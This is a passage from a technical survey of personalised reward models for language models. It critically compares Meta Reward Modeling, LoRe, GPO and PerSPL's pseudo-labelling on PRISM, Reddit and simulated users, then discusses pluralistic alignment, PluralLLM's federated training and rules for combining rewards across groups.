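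Training fits $A$ together with the weights of every training user. For a new user, $A$ stays fixed, and the program looks for the weights that best explain the examples:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_j -\log \sigma(w \cdot d_j), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

With a single example, LoRe's solution puts all the weight on the function that most favoured the chosen response. In the example above, the weights would be $(0, 1)$, as if the user didn't care about detail at all. Meta Reward Modeling's single step reached only $(0.325, 0.675)$ because it started from what people usually want. More examples make LoRe's solution less extreme, but most people in these datasets supply only a few.

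*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* uses a similar weighted sum and proves a bound on the error that depends on the number of raters as well as the number of examples. A thousand choices from ten people are therefore less useful than a thousand from a hundred people.

### Three families, or two separate questions

Cai and colleagues divide the field into three families. Methods with personalised inputs, such as GPO and Variational Preference Learning, give a shared model information about the user. Methods with personalised parameters, such as LoRe, store some weights for each user. The third family is meta-learning, which they present as a way to overcome the weaknesses of the other two. *PerSPL* uses the same division.

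But GPO is also trained by meta-learning, and its training, like the outer loop, rewards good predictions after adaptation. The division combines two separate questions, how a user's examples enter the model and whether the model is trained to adapt.

| How examples enter | Training practises adaptation | Training does not |
|---|---|---|
| As input | GPO, NP-BTL, FSPO | Few-shot prompting |
| As changes to weights | Meta Reward Modeling | LoRe, a separate model for each person |

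A comparison between GPO and Meta Reward Modeling therefore says little about the value of meta-learning. It compares two ways of using the examples.

### Results on PRISM and Reddit

Cai and colleagues used PRISM and Reddit TLDR, a collection of Reddit posts in which annotators chose the better of two summaries. After removing people with little data, they had 1,287 PRISM users with about six dialogues each and 40 Reddit annotators with about 3,750 comparisons each. They treated half the people in each dataset as unseen. They used half of each person's data for training or adaptation and half for testing, but on Reddit they limited training to 100 or 150 comparisons per user and adaptation to 50 per unseen user. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. The table shows average accuracy on unseen users.

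| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

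Meta Reward Modeling's best results use embeddings from a newer version of Skywork-Reward than the other methods had. With the same embeddings, its lead over the shared model is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit. Only the results with the newer embeddings are marked as statistically significant. Even that is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 20 splits reshuffle the same people and so are not independent tests.

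LoRe's result conflicts with the ten-point lead over the shared model that Bose and colleagues reported for unseen PRISM users. The two studies seem to have prepared the data differently. Skywork-Reward with no further training scored 57.3% on the Reddit comparisons in the earlier study and 62.6% in the later one, a five-point difference that can easily exceed a method's lead over a shared model.

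### What the ablations show about personalisation

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each version on unseen PRISM users.

| Version | All users | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| No extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of a weighted sum | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| No learned starting point | 63.1% | 36.1% |

The learned starting point makes the largest difference, at 1.8 points. Without it, the method is 1.1 points worse than the shared model, so more than half of the benefit comes from offsetting the harm done by fitting weights to a handful of choices.

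Another experiment varied the number of base functions. With one function, every user gets the same ranking unless their weight turns negative, so this version is effectively a shared reward model. Going from one function to two improved results only slightly, and adding more didn't help. Much of the method's small lead may therefore come from learning a better common ranking. Scoring new users with the starting weights before any adaptation would show whether this is true, but none of the ablations does this.

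### The worst-served tenth

Accuracy for a tenth of users is 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that existing methods fail people with atypical preferences. But they chose these users by their test results, and with few test comparisons some people will score badly by chance.

The size of this effect depends on the number of test comparisons per person, which Cai and colleagues do not give. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) extracted 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 PRISM participants, about 19 each, so half of a person's data would be about ten. If all users were equally easy to predict, with every prediction having a 65% chance of being right, and each user had ten test comparisons, the binomial distribution would give the unluckiest users' measured accuracy.

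| Users with the lowest scores | Reported accuracy | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Lowest fifth | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Lowest half | 53.2% | 52.8% |

Chance alone reproduces all three figures to within half a point. Users could still differ in how predictable they are. If each had twenty comparisons, chance would bring the lowest tenth down only to 46%, and the rest of the shortfall would be real. But the published figures are not good evidence that the model does worse than a coin flip for some group of users. A fair test would identify the worst-served users on one part of their test data and measure the model's accuracy for them on the rest.

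### Simulated users with guaranteed disagreement

*Using Context Is Not Enough* reran several of these methods in September 2026 on simulated users. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 contain two and four types of user who value different qualities in a response. PersonalLLM builds each user from a different mixture of existing reward models. Every method was built on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small language model, and reached the following accuracies.

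| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT, the paper's proposed method, also changes weights. For each past choice, it adds a small correction to a weight matrix inside the language model. This correction raises the scores of responses resembling the chosen one and lowers the scores of those resembling the rejected one. In a simplified one-layer model, reversing all of a user's choices exactly reverses their effect on every prediction.

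Language models that read the examples as text respond far less to such a reversal. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels left 86% of their initially correct predictions unchanged, compared with 22% for P-TTT. On UF-P-2, adding examples raised Qwen's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its test accuracy was only 53%. It had apparently learned to recognise training users by a shortcut, such as the questions they asked. This experiment did not include GPO.

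GPO's failure on these benchmarks is not typical of in-context methods. In a similar simulation, NP-BTL nearly matched models trained on a single type of user. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPO 30 to 300 comparisons from new PersonalLLM users, and it performed nearly as well as models trained on all of a person's data. Their embeddings came from Llama 2 7B, which is about fourteen times the size of the Qwen model. On another simulated dataset, in which users disagree about every pair, GPO learned almost nothing about individuals even with more training data.

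The choice of response pairs can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Bose and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, but they paired each simulated user's favourite of eight responses with the least favourite. Most of these choices are easy, and the shared model got 86% of them right, compared with 49% in the later test. LoRe beat the shared model by seven points when each user's preferences came almost entirely from one reward model, and by three points when users were more alike.

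### Why the survey gains do not appear here

GPO beat every rival on surveys, but on PRISM and Reddit it performs about as well as a shared reward model, which ignores the user. Part of this difference comes from the choice of baselines. The survey tests didn't include the equivalent baseline, the training groups' average answer, and GPO's lead over it might also have been small.

Survey data are also easier to learn from and predict. A country's answer combines many people's answers, so individual whims cancel out, and each example gives fairly exact percentages for several options. A choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information. If a person would pick a certain response 70% of the time, even a predictor that knows this exactly will be wrong 30% of the time.

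Survey groups also answer the same questions, whereas PRISM participants start their own conversations, so two people rarely judge the same text. Ryan and colleagues point out that several of a PRISM user's judgements usually concern one topic, so ten examples provide less information than ten independent ones would.

But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Meta Reward Modeling beat the shared model by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on new Reddit users, even though each user supplied 50 comparisons, more than three times as many examples as GPO received about Nigeria.

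Measuring accuracy on pairs misses some real differences between people. Raj fitted a straight line for each PRISM participant to convert a shared model's scores into that person's ratings from 0 to 100, and pulled the lines of people with little data towards the average. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, mainly because some people rate everything higher than others. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, since a rising line never changes which of two responses scores higher. On held-out users, the shared model reached 64.0%, almost the same as in Cai and colleagues' test.

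Noise in people's judgements limits every method by an unknown amount. According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even trained annotators agree only moderately when they judge personalised responses. They may disagree because their tastes differ or because their individual judgements are inconsistent, and telling these apart requires asking the same person the same question twice.

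The amount of real disagreement probably matters most. Dong and colleagues found that, for the five most active Reddit annotators, a majority vote matched each one's choices 81% to 87% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, but they are well above the 70% that the best personalised model reached on the larger set of annotators. A model that learned only what these annotators have in common could improve by ten points or more before their individual tastes became the main obstacle.

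## PerSPL: adding unlabelled responses through semi-supervised learning

Each comparison takes a person's time to judge, but language models can write thousands of responses with little human effort. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, often by having the model label the rest itself. In October 2026, Xu, Wei, Dong and colleagues applied this idea to individual users in *PerSPL*. On four benchmarks, their method predicted new users' choices more accurately than GPO, LoRe and a shared reward model. But it kept most of its lead without the unlabelled responses on the two benchmarks where they tested this.

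### Methods that learn one preference for everyone

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 43,750 labelled pairs of responses, a sixteenth of their data. The model then predicted the preferred response in each remaining pair. Their method, SSRM, keeps the predictions made with at least 80% confidence, treats these "pseudo-labels" as real labels, and trains the model again. After three rounds, accuracy on the original RewardBench test rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for training on all the real labels.

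SSRM needs existing pairs of responses, but in *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a language model generates its own. The model starts from 2,000 labelled pairs, writes two responses to each new prompt, and labels which is better using the score that DPO derives from the model's own probabilities. It then trains on these labels, giving less weight to the least certain tenth. An automated judge preferred the final model's responses to GPT-4's 21.1% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a model trained only on the 2,000 pairs. Correcting for response length changed these figures to 15.4% and 9.0%, so part of the gain came from longer responses.

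SSPO, the method in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), works with single responses. It finds the score threshold that best separates chosen from rejected responses in the labelled data, then labels each unlabelled response as good if it scores above the threshold and bad if it scores below. Trained with SSPO on 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses, Mistral 7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7%, against 18.2% for SPA with the same share of labels.

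The unlabelled responses in that test were often well written. When asked how to sew on a button, the trained model gave numbered steps, much like a response to a similar question in the unlabelled data. A model can learn from such text what most people consider a good answer, but not that a particular user would prefer a two-sentence answer.

### Why scores must be comparable across prompts

PerSPL draws on a pool of responses shared by all users. Each entry contains a prompt and one response, with no rating or user's name. To label an entry for a particular user, the program must predict from the score alone whether that user would have chosen the response.

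Ordinary reward models aren't trained to give scores that are comparable across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the chosen response to one prompt scores 101 and the rejected one 100, while the scores for a second prompt are 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold can label all four responses correctly, because the chosen response to the second prompt scores 99 points below the rejected response to the first.

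PerSPL therefore adds a penalty on the average of each pair's scores. With $r^+$ for the chosen response and $r^-$ for the rejected one, the usual Bradley–Terry penalty and the new one are

$$L_{\text{label}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)\big], \qquad L_{\text{centre}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

The pair (101, 100) has an average of 100.5 and a centring penalty of about 10,100, while (1, 0) has a penalty of 0.25. Moving both pairs to (0.5, −0.5) removes the penalty and leaves the difference within each pair unchanged. Any threshold between −0.5 and 0.5 then labels all four responses correctly.

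A real model can't adjust each pair's scores freely, because it computes them from embeddings of the prompt and response together. The prompt's topic affects both embeddings in a pair in much the same way. Centring discourages the model from using such shared features, which raise or lower both scores without helping to rank the responses.

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the errors that remain. Let $m$ be the average score of a pair, and let $L_{\text{cross}}$ be the penalty for ranking a chosen response from one pair against a rejected response from another pair by the same user. Then

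$$L_{\text{cross}} \le L_{\text{label}} + \tfrac14 \operatorname{Var}(m).$$

If the two pairs have score differences $d$ and $d'$ and averages $m$ and $m'$, the gap between the two responses is $\tfrac12(d + d') + (m - m')$. The term $m - m'$ acts as random error with variance $2\operatorname{Var}(m)$. Its positive and negative values cancel to first order, and the remaining effect raises the average penalty by at most $\tfrac18 \times 2\operatorname{Var}(m)$, because the second derivative of the logistic penalty never exceeds ¼.

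Centring also affects what a pseudo-label means. If one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two poor ones, centring treats the better response in each pair alike. A positive label therefore means that the user would probably pick this response over a typical alternative to the same prompt, not necessarily that they like it.

### From scores to pseudo-labels

The first round of training uses only labelled comparisons and minimises $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{centre}}$, with $\lambda = 0.01$. PerSPL then uses isotonic regression to fit a curve $f_u$ for each user that turns a response's score into the probability that the user would choose it. Chosen responses count as 1 and rejected ones as 0, and the curve is constrained never to fall as the score rises.

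Suppose a user has made three comparisons, with scores of (0.7, 0.2), (0.4, −0.3) and (−0.1, −0.6), chosen response first.

| Score | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's verdict | Rejected | Rejected | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen | Chosen |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The verdicts at −0.1 and 0.2 are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their average, 0.5. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it labels a response from the pool "chosen" if the probability is above 0.8 and "rejected" if it is below 0.2. For this user, it labels a response with a score of 0.5 "chosen" and discards one with a score of 0. Another user has a different curve and different scores, so the same response can get the opposite label.

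The next round trains on these labels with

$$L_{\text{unlabelled}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[z \log \sigma(r - \delta_u) + (1 - z)\log \sigma(\delta_u - r)\big].$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a positive pseudo-label and 0 for a negative one, and $\delta_u$ is the lowest score at which the user's curve reaches 0.5, which is −0.1 in the example. The total penalty from the second round on is

$$\alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{unlabelled}} + \lambda L_{\text{centre}},$$

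with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the benchmark. Each round starts again from random weights and ends by replacing all the pseudo-labels.

The fitted probabilities are probably too extreme. In the example, the curve fitted to the user's three comparisons gives a probability of 1 to every response scoring above 0.4. PerSPL also fits the curve to the same comparisons that trained the weights, which the model separates better than it would new ones. The confidence threshold may therefore remove few of the wrong labels. On HelpSteer2, lowering the threshold to 0.5, which keeps nearly every response, reduced accuracy by only 0.19 points.

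PerSPL scores responses the same way as LoRe, and for a new user it also fits only the weights on the base functions. On three of the four benchmarks it uses two base functions, whose weights add up to one, so a single number describes each user.

### Results for new users

Two of the benchmarks, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, have simulated users. HelpSteer2 contains people's ratings of responses on five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and each simulated user weighs those qualities differently. The other two contain the choices of real people, but only 40 people in Reddit TLDR and 38 in Chatbot Arena. The researchers treated half of the users on each benchmark as new. The table shows accuracy for the new users, averaged over five runs.

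| Benchmark | Users | Examples per new user | Shared reward model | GPO | LoRe | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 10 | 63.2% | 66.4% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| Reddit, 100 per training user | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 64.6% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Reddit, 150 per training user | Real | 50 | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
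| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 81.0% |

All four methods used the same embeddings, from a newer version of Skywork-Reward. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit, PerSPL led its closest rival, Meta Reward Modeling (not in the table), by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

The shared model and GPO seem to have trained badly in some of these tests. On HelpSteer2, Skywork-Reward's scores without further training were right 67.4% of the time, more often than either method. On Reddit, both methods scored two to four points lower than in the tests by Cai and colleagues, although Xu and colleagues followed the same division of users and labels. With a more varied set of PersonalLLM users, GPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across the five runs, so training probably failed in at least one. The results may therefore overstate PerSPL's advantage over these two methods.

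PerSPL's lead on Chatbot Arena is based on little data. The 38 people supplied 571 test comparisons, so its overall advantage of 2.2 points over LoRe amounts to about a dozen comparisons. As in the tests by Cai and colleagues, the runs only reshuffled the same people. The unlabelled pool was also unusually relevant, because its 3,166 responses came from the same 38 people's other conversations. A company that stores its users' chats would have such a pool, but not for someone who has just signed up.

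### The contribution of unlabelled text

Comparing PerSPL with GPO does not isolate the effect of unlabelled text, because PerSPL also has a different scoring function and fits weights to each user, whereas GPO takes the examples as input. LoRe is a fairer comparison because it has the same scoring function as PerSPL, but Xu and colleagues ran LoRe's published code, so training details may still differ.

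The ablations isolate the effect of the unlabelled text by removing parts of PerSPL and leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows accuracy for new users. "Varied" means that the simulated users differ more from one another.

| Version | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, varied | Reddit, 100 | Reddit, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 66.4% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 70.1% | 64.8% | 68.4% | 67.7% |
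| PerSPL, labelled data only | 71.1% | 64.5% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| With centring | 71.0% | 64.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% |
| With unlabelled text, no centring | 69.7% | 63.2% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Full PerSPL | 71.2% | 65.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |

With labelled data alone, PerSPL was already 3.7 to 5.1 points ahead of GPO. It was also one to two points ahead of LoRe in three of the four settings. PerSPL and LoRe have the same scoring function, so the lead over LoRe must come from PerSPL's training.

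With centring, unlabelled text added 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0 points for new users in the four settings, and only the 0.6 was clearly distinguishable from zero. For users in the training data, it added between 0.5 and 1.8 points, a clear gain in every setting. New users probably gain less because PerSPL adjusts only one number for them, which takes little data to estimate, so 50 real comparisons leave little for the pseudo-labels to improve.

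Real labels helped somewhat more. On the varied version of HelpSteer2, raising the number of labelled examples per new user from 10 to 50 improved the average over old and new users by half a point, and the average for new users alone by about one point. The ablations did not cover Chatbot Arena, so it's unclear how much the unlabelled text contributed to PerSPL's lead there, which was its largest on real users.

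Without centring, adding unlabelled text lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 7.1 points for new users and by 2.9 to 6.5 points for training users, which supports the argument about comparable scores. The evidence that centring works by producing better pseudo-labels is mixed. In a separate test of models trained only on labelled data, centring raised the accuracy of the most confident tenth of the pseudo-labels by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2 but made no clear difference on Reddit.

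### Responses from other generators

In practice, the models that wrote the unlabelled responses may differ from those that wrote the labelled ones. To test this case on PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues used labelled responses from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and replaced part of the unlabelled pool with responses from Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. Because accuracy on the original data left little room for improvement, they also reversed a fifth of the labels.

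| Unlabelled responses from the two other models | Gain, all users | Gain, training users | Gain, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 4.25 | 2.17 |
| Half | 2.14 | 3.24 | 1.05 |
| All | 0.66 | 1.54 | −0.21 |

The gains are in percentage points over the same model trained only on labelled data. When the whole pool came from the other two models, new users no longer gained anything, and the small overall improvement came entirely from the training users.

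These gains are larger than those in the ablations, perhaps because pseudo-labels help more when many real labels are wrong. If a user's model has learned mostly from correct labels, the pseudo-labels it gives to thousands of other responses can outweigh a few reversed choices. PerSPL's lead over Meta Reward Modeling on HelpSteer2 also grew with the share of reversed labels, reaching 5.1 points at 40% and 6.7 points at 50%. When half the labels are reversed, they contain no information about anyone's preferences, so the 6.7-point lead can't come from learning those preferences better. It must come from some other difference between the two models or from chance, and the same may be true of part of the lead at 40%.

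### Semi-supervised learning compared with in-context learning

GPO and PerSPL both learn from other people's labels and need some labels from the new user. GPO uses the new user's labels in a single pass, while PerSPL has to fit weights and a curve to that user, label responses from the pool, and fit the weights again. These steps take little computing power because the program can store the embeddings in advance, but it still has to keep a few numbers for each person and update them when new choices arrive.

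GPO's mask prevents each target from affecting the predictions for the others, whereas PerSPL's predictions depend on the pool of unlabelled responses. A larger or more relevant pool might improve those predictions, and an unsuitable one might make them worse.

Modelling connections between targets did not help Zhao and colleagues, but their survey questions were probably in the model's training data. Unlabelled items can help more when the text is new to the model, as most chatbot responses are.

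### Putting unlabelled examples in the context

A transformer can in principle do both, by reading labelled and unlabelled examples together and using the unlabelled ones without any change to its weights. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, studied how. Each example has features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of $+1$, $-1$ or, if the label is missing, 0. A single layer of linear attention computes

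$$\hat{\mu}_0 = \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

much like the one-layer predictor in *In-Context Reward Adaptation*. Unlabelled examples are multiplied by zero and have no effect. Li and colleagues proved that the best such layer ignores them, however many there are.

With more layers, the transformer can use $\hat{\mu}_0$ to give every example a provisional label, $x_i \cdot \hat{\mu}_0$, and then recompute the sum:

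$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \sum_i (x_i \cdot \hat{\mu}_0)\, x_i.$$

This is a round of pseudo-labelling inside the network. The number of rounds a transformer can represent grows exponentially with its depth, and a transformer with two layers already did well in the experiments.

Suppose the two features are how detailed and how polite a response is compared with the average. A user liked one response with features (1, 1), and there are two unlabelled responses, (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The first estimate is $\hat{\mu}_0 = (1, 1)$, which gives detail and politeness equal weight. The provisional labels are 2 for the liked response and 2 and −2 for the others, so

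$$\hat{\mu}_1 = 2\,(1, 1) + 2\,(2, 0) - 2\,(-2, 0) = (10, 2).$$

The new estimate gives detail five times as much weight as politeness, although the user has supplied no further judgements. The estimate changed because the unlabelled responses vary only in detail.

This change is an improvement in the setting that Li and colleagues analysed. Their examples form two clusters, one for each label, so the direction in which the examples vary most also separates the labels. Preferences may not follow this pattern, because the responses in a shared pool vary in the same directions for everyone, while people differ in what they care about. The estimate above is better for a user who wants detail and worse for one who wants politeness.

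Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, built a transformer whose first part compares all the examples with one another and computes new features from the distances between them. The second part predicts the missing labels from those features. In tests on geometric shapes and images, this transformer beat their other methods when labels were scarce. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) also combines labelled and unlabelled examples in one prompt, and studies whether step-by-step reasoning helps a transformer use the unlabelled ones.

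None of these studies tests preferences, and no published preference predictor seems to work this way. Li and colleagues did improve existing in-context predictors for tables of data by running them several times and feeding their predictions for unlabelled rows back in as provisional labels. A researcher could try the same with GPO by adding its predictions for unrated responses to the context. But marking missing scores with zero would not work, because zero can be a real score in GPO's survey data.

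### How an early error can become entrenched

If the user in the example cares about politeness, further rounds of pseudo-labelling make the estimate worse, because each round builds on the previous round's mistake. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that image classifiers trained this way overfit to their own wrong labels. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the problem gets worse with fewer real labels and probably arises mostly early in training. Personalised prediction has very few real labels per user, and the earliest pseudo-labels depend on those few.

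The damage may fall mainly on unusual people. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found that semi-supervised learning helps most with the classes or groups that a model already predicts well. In one experiment on photographs, accuracy rose for cars, which the model initially recognised well, and fell for dogs, which it recognised badly. They argue that groups with low initial accuracy get worse pseudo-labels, and that training on these reinforces the errors.

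By the same reasoning, PerSPL should produce mostly correct pseudo-labels for a user with common tastes, because its base functions fit most people, but it may produce many wrong ones for a user with rare tastes. The confidence threshold offers little protection, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

PerSPL has some safeguards. Real comparisons remain in every round and make up 60% to 80% of the weighting. Because training restarts from random weights, an error can persist only through the pseudo-labels. A new user also has few adjustable numbers, which limits the damage bad labels can do. But this restriction also means that if none of the base functions reflects what a person cares about, no choice of weights will predict that person's preferences well.

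Xu and colleagues say that they have not measured how accurate the pseudo-labels are for different groups of users, and their results are averages. A gain of half a point could be a small benefit for everyone, or a larger one for most people and a loss for a few. A researcher could find out by identifying the people whose preferences the labelled-only model predicts badly, then checking on separate comparisons whether adding unlabelled text made predictions for them better or worse. Chatbot Arena has only about 15 test comparisons per person, which is too few for this, but the Reddit annotators made thousands each.

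## PluralLLM and pluralistic alignment: serving many groups at once

The methods described so far predict what one group or person wants. A company that runs one chatbot for millions of people also has to decide what to do when those people want different things. Accurate predictions solve only part of this problem, which is called pluralistic alignment.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of a country or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

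In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton pluralistic model describes all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility answers from that point of view. A distributionally pluralistic model recommends a broad expansion in half its conversations.

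Predicting an unseen group's preferences helps most directly with steering, and Sorensen and colleagues list GPO among the methods for it. A system can use a few of the group's judgements to steer towards its preferences, even if nobody has described the group in words. A predictor can also help a model match a population's answers, but somebody must first choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match, but they have no answer. For Overton pluralism, a predictor could estimate how much support each position has, which would make a fringe view less likely to seem as widely held as the mainstream one, but it can't determine which positions are reasonable.

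Most research has focused on the other two kinds. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that state both a pluralistic aim and the real population against which success is measured. They recorded 18 cases of matching a distribution, 16 of steering and only 4 of Overton pluralism, counting a paper once for each combination of aim and type of population. Ordinary chatbot training may already encourage Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that trained chatbots write longer replies, each covering several answers that the base model would have given separately. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately trains a single small model to do this.

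Steering works well when each group can have its own reply. When all groups share one reply, or one set of model weights, the predictions show how much each group would like each option but not which option to choose.

### PluralLLM: training a shared predictor on separate data

GPO's training program needs every group's answers in one place. In *PluralLLM*, released in March 2025, Srewa and colleagues train the same predictor while each group's data stays on that group's own computer. They use a standard technique called federated learning, which repeats four steps:

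1. A central server sends the predictor's current weights to every training group.
2. Each group trains its own copy for six local epochs. In each one, the program draws new context examples and targets from the group's data.
3. Each group sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them.

With $\theta_g^t$ for the weights that group $g$ returns in round $t$ and $|D_g|$ for the size of its dataset, the averaging step is

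$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{g} p_g\,\theta_g^t, \qquad p_g = \frac{|D_g|}{\sum_{g'} |D_{g'}|}.$$

Suppose three groups have 1,000, 600 and 400 items, so their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they return values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 for one of the predictor's weights, the new value is $0.05 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.19$. A group's influence depends on how many items it has rather than how many people it represents, so a small country that answered many survey questions counts for more than a large one that answered few.

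An unseen group receives the trained predictor and supplies its own examples as context, so its answers don't have to leave its computer either. This protects the group's answers from other groups, but not from whoever collects them from its members. The predictor's weights can also reveal something about the training data, a risk that Srewa and colleagues mention but do not test. Their data were published survey percentages.

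### Comparing rounds with epochs

Srewa and colleagues used GPO's groups and Alpaca's embeddings, training on 60% of the groups (about eight of the fourteen countries) and testing on the rest. Averaged over four runs, federated training gave an alignment score on the unseen groups about 4% higher than central training did. The federated predictor converged at round 634 and the central one at epoch 1,180. They describe this as 46% faster convergence.

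But a federated round involves more training than a central epoch, because each group trains six times per round, while the program trains on each group only once per epoch.

| | PluralLLM | Central training |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds or epochs until convergence | 634 | 1,180 |
| Training passes per group until convergence | 3,804 | 1,180 |
| Training passes per group in the full run | 7,800 | 1,300 |

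By this count, PluralLLM needed about three times as much computation to converge. It could still finish sooner because the groups train at the same time. With eight groups, a central computer would make 9,440 passes one after another, while each federated group would make 3,804. That advantage comes from using eight computers, and slow connections to the server would reduce it.

The extra training may also explain the higher alignment score. Both runs stopped after 1,300 rounds or epochs, by which time the federated predictor had trained on each group six times as often as the central one. A predictor counts as converged once its loss is within about 5% of its value at the end of the run, so even one that is still slowly improving "converges" shortly before its run stops. The central predictor converged at epoch 1,180 of 1,300. Training it for 7,800 epochs would show whether federated averaging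 has any benefit of its own. In these results, keeping the groups' data apart did not make the predictor worse.

### What a fairness index near 1 means

To check whether the predictor serves some groups better than others, Srewa and colleagues calculate a fairness index from the groups' alignment scores. With $\mu$ for the average score and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation,

$$\text{FI} = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2}.$$

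Both training methods scored close to 1, the highest possible value. The following invented scores show how little this reveals.

| Three groups' alignment scores | Average | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The index is 0.99 even when the best-served group is 20 points ahead of the worst-served one, and it is perfect when the predictor does equally badly for every group. Even an uninformed guess often gets an alignment score of 0.7 or more, so scores tend to be high and close together, and the index is almost guaranteed to be near 1. The lowest group score would be more informative.

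### Combining the groups' rewards

In their December 2025 follow-up, Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma with such predictors and compared several ways of combining the countries' rewards into one, including taking the average, the lowest or the highest.

The choice of rule can change which response wins. Suppose three groups give two responses the following rewards.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest | Highest |
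|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A, which two groups like very much, has the best average reward. B has the best minimum reward and is twice as good as A for group 3. Better predictions would not settle which to choose, because the rewards in this example are already exact.

The three rules are special cases of one formula for $N$ groups with rewards $r_g$:

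$$\text{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha r_g}\right).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the result approaches the average. Large negative values bring it close to the lowest reward, and large positive values bring it close to the highest. In the example, B gets 0.60 whatever the value of $\alpha$, and A falls below that when $\alpha$ is less than about −2.3. At $\alpha = -5$, A gets 0.50. By setting $\alpha$, a developer decides how much the other groups' gains can make up for group 3's loss.

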